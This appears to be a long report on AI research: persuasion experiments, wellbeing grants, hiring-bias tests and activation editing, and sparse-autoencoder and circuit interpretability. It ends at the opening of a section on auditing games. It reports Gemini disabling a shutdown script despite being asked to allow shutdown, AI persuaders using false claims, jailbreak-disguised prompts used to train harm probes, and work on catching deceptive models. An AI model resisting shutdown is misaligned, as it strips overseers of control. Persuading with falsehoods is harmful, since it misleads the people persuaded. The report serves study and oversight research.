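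AI also did better with people who initially opposed the position, persuading 48% of them to support it, while the human groups persuaded 24% to 34%.

The models had an advantage in length and speed. They replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error under 2 points either way.

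Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the drop in persuasiveness. The limits on speed and length cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The limits were randomly assigned, so they very probably caused the drop in persuasiveness. The evidence that having fewer claims caused it is weaker, because nobody varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

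False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An automated system checked the claims, so individual verdicts may be wrong.

A persuasive AI can still be accurate. Some of the models were more accurate than the human groups, while others were far less accurate. But if audiences can't tell the difference, a political campaign has little reason to make its AI accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that truthfulness will depend mainly on the people who train and deploy the models.

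In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, people may be more careful with larger sums or with money they have earned elsewhere.

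Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers heard back from 2,782 participants in the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single chat just before an election could therefore matter more than one a year earlier, unless people talk to the AI repeatedly, which the researchers did not test.

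The setting was also artificial. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and few voters would give a political campaign 14 minutes of their attention. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, a rule meant to keep out AI-generated messages. Canvassers may also do better face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues accept these limits but reply that AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. They add that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by inattentive answers or by a wish to please the researchers. These are good reasons to think opinions really changed, but they don't show that AI would persuade people better than a trusted friend or a doctor would.

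The researchers do not report that their findings changed a model or a rule. The institute's policy doesn't allow the team to share the transcripts, apart from 24 example conversations, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outside researchers from checking most of the fact-checking.

### Grants for outside research on wellbeing

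In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $5 million programme to fund independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The programme also offers access to Anthropic's models and technical support. ICTworks puts the typical grant at $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams, and gives a deadline of 21 September. Anthropic will not veto or delay the findings, and the teams must publish their work as open source.

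The suggested topics, which follow closely from the studies of Claude and ChatGPT, include detecting harmful emotional dependence and measuring whether a model's answers serve the user or merely keep the conversation going. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises applicants to define what counts as a pass or fail, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. For example, a model that refused to discuss break-ups would avoid encouraging an unhealthy attachment after one, but it would also fail to help someone who needed advice.

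The money is for evaluations, tests that any developer can run on a model. Outside tests could help with the problem of Claude labelling its own conversations, but they can't replace long studies of people.

OpenAI has also paid for outside research. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and attracted more than 1,000 applications by late January 2026. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) added $5 million in September 2026 for research on people aged 13 to 17. All the participants in the persuasion experiments were adults, and the average age in the ChatGPT trial was about 40, so neither result can safely be applied to teenagers.

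## Bias in simulated hiring, found and reduced inside the model

Job applicants may never talk to the language model that screens their résumés, so experiments on users can't show whether it treats applicants fairly. Researchers test this by changing the name on an application. Discrimination is one of the societal risks named in the 2023 pledge, and in 2025 two researchers used interpretability to reduce it in simulated hiring.

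### Anthropic's 2023 test of hypothetical decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to make a job offer, approve a mortgage or grant parole. A yes was always good for the person concerned. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts. They compared how likely Claude 2.0 was to output yes across these groups.

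Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. Race had a smaller effect when the only clue to it was a name.

Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of these differences. Two of the most effective additions were stating that discrimination was illegal and asking Claude to decide as if it had seen a profile without protected characteristics. The average remaining effect would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%, and Claude's decisions still correlated closely with its original ones (about 0.92). But the candidates' descriptions were only a paragraph long, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés might change the results.

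### Realistic details bring the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic found that tests for bias needed to be more realistic. They took real résumés of IT workers, changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

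The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models with published weights. With a short prompt, the average gap in interview rates between Black and White names was below 2 percentage points in all seven. They then added to the prompt the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, Claude selected candidates with Black names for interviews 8.9 points more often than candidates with White names and identical résumés. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemini and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

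The passages praising diversity on Meta's careers page don't explain the gaps, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Badly worded instructions don't explain the gaps either. One of the four instructions explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, and with that instruction Google's Gemma-3 12B still selected candidates with Black names for interviews 9.9 points more often.

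In some cases, asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the race gap, to about zero for Gemini and about 4 points for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, Gemini's gap rose again to about 7 points. Karvonen and Marks could not predict which combination of details would cause a gap, so an employer who finds a prompt that works can't assume it will still work after editing the job advert.

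### What the models wrote about their decisions

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no response that mentioned race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either there.

In one example, the candidate had long experience in military IT. Claude recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, writing that the core skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude rejected the same résumé, partly because of the candidate's military background and lack of experience at a modern technology company.

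Arcuschin and colleagues later tested seven models on the same set of résumés. They found that five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, without mentioning this in their responses. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the 2025 study. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes added that the attribute was irrelevant, so a mention doesn't prove that race affected the decision.

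### Setting race and gender to a neutral value

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's activations directly, using a method called affine concept editing. They estimated one direction for race and another for gender by subtracting average activations, as in the mortgage study, using the hypothetical decisions from Anthropic's 2023 study. They then divided each number in a direction by how much that number normally varies, so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate, and scaled the direction to length 1.

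Each group's average activation has a component along this direction, which says how far it lies in that direction. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups' components. While the model reads a résumé, the software replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction, b is the neutral value and v·u is the component of v along u. To calculate v·u, multiply the matching numbers in v and u and add the results.

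Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers that normally vary by the same amount. The average is (2, 1) for White names and (8, 9) for Black names. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The components of the two averages along u are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 = 12, so b = 7. The table shows what happens to one résumé under two names.

| Name on the résumé | v | v·u | (v·u − b)u | v′ |
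|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | (6, −2) | 2 | −5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4) | (9, 2) |
| Black | (12, 6) | 12 | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) | (9, 2) |

After the edit the two versions are identical, so the rest of the model produces the same output for both. In a real model, the difference between two names doesn't lie exactly along u, so some of it remains. Karvonen and Marks therefore made the edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

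Ordinary steering, as in the mortgage study, would add the same amount to both versions and leave the difference between them unchanged. Setting the component to zero would remove the difference, but it would move both versions to (4.8, −3.6), far from the activations the model normally computes. Doing this to the Gemma-3 models damaged them so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

### The remaining bias and the side effects

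The next table shows how much more often each model interviewed candidates with Black names than candidates with White names, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured White names. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit | Change in MMLU score |
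|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |

The edit also worked when race was much less obvious. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and those from the mostly White ones by 2.2 points after it. This is good evidence that the direction represents more than names, because the prompts used to find it mentioned no such colleges.

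Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but that figure is an average over the four instructions. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still selected women for interviews 5.4 percentage points more often than men.

The edit had a larger side effect on overall interview rates. It raised Gemma-3 12B's rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation here, because the rate rose even for candidates with Black names, the group the model had favoured. It interviewed 58.6% of them before the edit and about 67% of both groups afterwards. In Mistral the overall rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9%, almost entirely because the model interviewed fewer candidates with Black names.

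The race and gender directions may overlap with others that affect hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a direction for expertise, and steering along it changed how often models hired people from the same set of résumés. If the edit also shifts a direction like that one, it could raise or lower everybody's chances. Equal interview rates don't show whether the edited model still picks good candidates, so an employer would need to check that separately.

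There is also less evidence that the fix generalises than that the bias does. Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed the bias but did not test the edit. In earlier work that Karvonen and Marks cite, a related method roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models but generalised poorly to prompts in other formats.

### Hiding the information from the model

Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on the four models with published weights. An employer that uses Claude or GPT would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

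A simpler option is to remove race and gender from the application before the model sees it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, using 65 hypothetical decisions. Instructions to ignore race and gender reduced the average bias towards some groups but moved individual answers further from those the model gave without that information. Asking GPT-4.1 to imagine that it didn't know race or gender more than doubled this distance.

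The researchers then let each model send a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of itself, so that the copy's answer can't depend on anything left out. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option only 24% of the time, and a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns. Ordinary software could do the censoring more reliably. According to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), one hiring system already in use masks personal information before its model scores a résumé.

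Removing names and pronouns from a résumé takes less work than editing activations and doesn't damage the model. Removal works less well for clues such as a college or a club, which may also be relevant to the job. Editing activations has an advantage there, because the model can still use that part of the résumé.

### Evidence from newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 pairs of candidates per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on large US employers. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

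GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but it may not hold for longer prompts. The prompts used here gave only the firm, job title, location and date, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they added a description of the company.

The preference for women and Black candidates seems to come largely from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after this stage. The advantage for both groups grew about fivefold, although the models also became much more responsive to qualifications. This fits a 2023 suggestion by Tamkin and colleagues that training against racism and sexism might have overshot.

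Across the post-trained models in the study, simulated screeners chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, and post-training had increased this gap. Karvonen and Marks edited only two traits, each with two groups, so their results don't show whether their method would help disabled or older applicants.

Some studies find bias in the opposite direction. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan in which résumé screening disadvantaged Black and female names. Writing for Brookings, they explain that they simulated the stage at which software narrows a large pool of applicants for a job. Their system retrieved matching résumés rather than asking a chatbot for a yes or no, which may explain the difference. Employers therefore need to test the system they use.

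### Real employers and other meanings of fairness

All these decisions were simulated. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from one industry and no detailed job descriptions, and they did not test the edit in an employer's hiring system. Having a recruiter review the model's choices is a weak safeguard. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people worked with simulated models that had racial preferences. When the bias was moderate, participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

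In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

The tests with swapped names measure equal treatment, which means making the same decision about résumés that are identical except for the name. Employers and regulators also look at adverse impact, which compares how often a system selects real applicants from different groups. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, if it preferred candidates with unpaid internships, it might reject more people from poorer groups without reacting to names.

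Tamkin and colleagues declined to say how far developers should correct a preference for disadvantaged groups, because people disagree about affirmative action. They described their prompts as a dial that companies and governments could set. The internal edit is less flexible because it sets the dial to neutral. Neutrality is reasonable for race in an interview decision, but it fits disability less well. As Wang and colleagues point out, US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment, and a model can't account for the need for accommodation if it can't register the disability.

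## Taking a model's computation apart: sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Karvonen and Marks could remove race and gender from a hiring decision because they knew which concepts to look for and had examples of them. Their method doesn't help with a concept nobody has thought of. To find such concepts, researchers try to split a model's activations into recognisable parts without choosing the parts in advance. They then try to trace how those parts combine to produce an answer.

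### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and only two numbers to represent them. One solution is to space the colours evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The check for a colour multiplies the matching numbers in the activation and the colour's direction, adds the results, and changes a negative total to zero.

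| Colours present | Activation | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single colour comes through perfectly, two together each come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement works well only if the colours seldom occur together. Many concepts in language seldom do. For example, few texts discuss tax law, rabbits and volcanoes together. But the first neuron's value is −0.5 for both green and blue, so you can't distinguish them from that neuron alone.

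The readings in the table use the formula f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives for a set of toy networks. Here x is the activation, the columns of W are the directions, b is zero, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. A team at Anthropic trained those networks for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that they store extra features this way, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The team also warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

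### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition does occur in language models, the concepts are still present in the activations, but along directions that nobody knows. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each feature in a large dictionary. Its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

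z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training also sets the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The dictionary has many more features than an activation has numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a Gemma model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers.

A dictionary that large can rebuild the same activation in countless ways. Training favours ways that are both accurate and sparse, by minimising the average of this loss over many activations:

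loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, with weight λ. The penalty reflects the assumption that only a few concepts matter at any one point in a text.

Suppose the activation is (3.2, 3.9), the dictionary has three features, and b_dec is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's calculation | Result | Strength after ReLU |
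|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.2 − 3.9 − 1 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.9 − 3.2 − 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 − 0.04 | 5 | 5 |

Only feature 3 is active, so the decoder produces 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (3.2, 3.9) − (3, 4) = (0.2, −0.1), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.05 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.55. An encoder that used features 1 and 2 at strengths of 3.2 and 3.9 would rebuild the activation exactly, but its loss would be 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Training therefore pushes the encoder toward using feature 3 alone, despite the small error.

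With λ at 0.01, the exact version would have the lower loss, 0.071 compared with 0.10. So the concepts an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chose. The loss also doesn't measure meaning, so people, or another language model, label each feature afterwards by reading texts on which it is active.

The leftover error is whatever the dictionary doesn't capture. It might be noise or contain a concept that the dictionary lacks. Even a small error can matter if it lies along one of the few directions that later layers are sensitive to.

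The error also matters when researchers switch a feature off to see what it does. If they replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, they also remove the error, and can't tell which of the two changes affected the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an edit that keeps the error by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation. In the example, subtracting feature 3's contribution of (3, 4) leaves (0.2, −0.1).

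### Scaling up, and whether the features are real

The first sparse autoencoders for language models worked on small networks and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI scaled it to GPT-4. OpenAI's design, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation instead of using the penalty in the formula above. These results showed that the method could work on commercial models, which had been uncertain, but left open whether the features were the concepts the models themselves used.

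That is hard to check because there is no list of Claude's true concepts to compare the features with. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation combined about 20 of these directions into a vector of 100 numbers. They then trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity.

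When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three designs found almost none. In a more realistic test, where some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%. Yet all four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation. The directions they missed were mostly the rare ones. This is worrying for safety work because a concept such as a plan to deceive an auditor might be rare in the text used for training.

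The same researchers also trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma and Llama models, but held part of each at or near random values. These versions did nearly as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily features could be explained, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds because none of the versions was completely random. In one, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, so it could still have a learned component of up to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Their results support that conclusion but don't show that the features are meaningless.

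### Tracing how Claude plans a rhyme

A list of active features shows which concepts are present, but not how they lead to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Each graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

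They began by building a replacement model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, whose neurons process the information at each token. The replacement model swaps the MLPs for a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder, as the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP does with its input, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to its own layer and to later ones.

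*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers fully substitute this kind of replacement, its most likely next token matches the original model's on only about half of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a corrected version for each prompt, copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding "error nodes" to make up the difference between each MLP's output and its imitation.

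*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. The match is not evidence of the features' quality, because error nodes would guarantee it even with a useless dictionary.

With the attention patterns and other complicating steps held fixed, each feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. In an invented example, a feature for Texas has an input of 10, made up of 6 from features for Dallas, 1 from a feature for "state" and 3 from an error node. The researchers drew these contributions as arrows, deleted the ones that hardly affected the output, and grouped related features by hand.

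One of their graphs shows how Haiku finished a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and Haiku wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that Haiku had found possible rhymes before it began the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time could in principle improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" feature then helped to produce the last word of the line.

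A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test this one, the researchers went back to the original model, suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they made the change at the line break, which fits planning better than improvisation. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Claude didn't plan or the dictionary had no feature for the word it planned.

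The researchers also went back to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That answer would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". The graph did, however, show some shortcuts of that kind alongside the two-step route.

Some checks of this sort are less informative. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Even these changes can mislead, as in a case Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, where an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using before the edit.

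Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. One well-tested case is enough to show that a language model can plan ahead, but the method falls well short of routine inspection, which would have to work on any prompt the inspector cared about.

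Newer designs have raised coverage a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts using two scores. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each node comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, and the best design scored 0.902. The replacement score measures how much influence can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The best design scored 0.617 on this measure, up from 0.577 for a simpler one, so more than a third of the influence still passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Small gaps compound over several steps, so if every step were 90% explained, a chain of five would be only 59% explained.

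### DeepMind's test against simple probes

In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task better than simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected autoencoders to do well because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

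The training set for the probes had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones were made to look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

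An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means it rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A probe that used only the best single feature from an autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

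The leftover error was part of the problem, because the autoencoder's reconstruction left out some of the information that a linear probe needed. A probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others like it before running the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

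Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder may have worked as intended. Or Gemma may represent the concept, but the autoencoder failed to learn it. They argued that the autoencoder was the wrong tool for this job in either case. The team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them, but it kept them as one of its tools and didn't tell others to stop working on them.

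One failed task would be weak grounds for such a decision, but other groups had reported similar failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes in difficult conditions where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. Adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. In a blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they admit that they had repeatedly misread early results as promising, and that the gains disappeared when they compared them with a strong baseline. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also took part in DeepMind's test, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

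Results for steering are similar. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Directions computed by subtracting average activations scored 84.5, while the same subtraction done with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying ordinary directions before an autoencoder when the aim is to change a model's behaviour. According to the survey, autoencoders are easier to justify when researchers want one detailed set of features to reuse across many questions, or don't yet know what they are looking for.

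### The pragmatic programme and the replies to it

In December 2025 DeepMind's team drew on this experience to set out a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks and now started from a safety problem. For each problem, it would choose a measurable "proxy task" to stand in for the real goal, then try the simplest method first.

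The team admitted that it had been a mistake to spend much of 2024 making autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't measure whether a tool can catch a deceptive model.

One of its examples didn't require access to the model's activations. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that its computer would shut down partway through. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers wrote that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

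In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where ordinary steering had worked better than more complex methods at reducing Claude's awareness of being tested before a release.

Some researchers think the new approach gives up too much. A commenter on the post argued that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should keep doing curiosity-driven work, though its members differ on how many. But it thinks this work already attracts too many people, because many of them enjoy it most.

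*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more sharply that judging interpretability against methods that never look inside a model rewards better scores over better understanding. (It is equally critical of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.) The risk of favoring scores is real, but a proxy task can also test understanding. In one of DeepMind's examples, researchers compete to find a goal that somebody else has trained into a model.

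The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal things researchers didn't know to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is trained to detect. The linear probe for harmful intent needed thousands, and nobody could have collected examples of a model planning a rhyme without first suspecting that it did so. DeepMind's team accepts this argument. It calls autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" and credits them with helping to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing.

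Even for discovery, simpler methods may work about as well as autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets about as well with simple methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. They studied only probing and related uses, though, and say they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

Lindsey and colleagues would judge a method mainly by what it discovers, as people judge a microscope. That is reasonable for basic science, but a safety team also needs to know how often the method misses something that is there, which it can't learn from successful cases alone.

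### Models trained to be easier to read

These methods all try to untangle an already trained model. Researchers at OpenAI instead tried to train models that were less tangled to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

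The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuit was, on average, about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance, which shows that the model relied on it.

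The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second so that the model predicts the matching closing mark. The circuit has no error nodes. Working out a circuit by hand took about a day.

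Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Correctly predicting an error nobody had seen before is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a convincing label on a feature would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

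However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. It is also still hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some circuits were messier than the one for quotation marks. The researchers concede that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture, which would mean Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about those models.

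Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to make the approach useful anyway. They could build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger ones. Or they could train a sparse model to imitate an existing model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception. In an early trial, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one by translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second trial on a different task had a weaker effect.

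A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. One of the ordinary models compared, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights, far fewer than a large commercial model.

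## Tests of whether auditors can find a planted goal

Researchers can test interpretability tools against a known answer by training a hidden goal into a model and asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. They call this an auditing game. The planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cited in 2025 was an auditing game.

### A model that secretly pleases its grader

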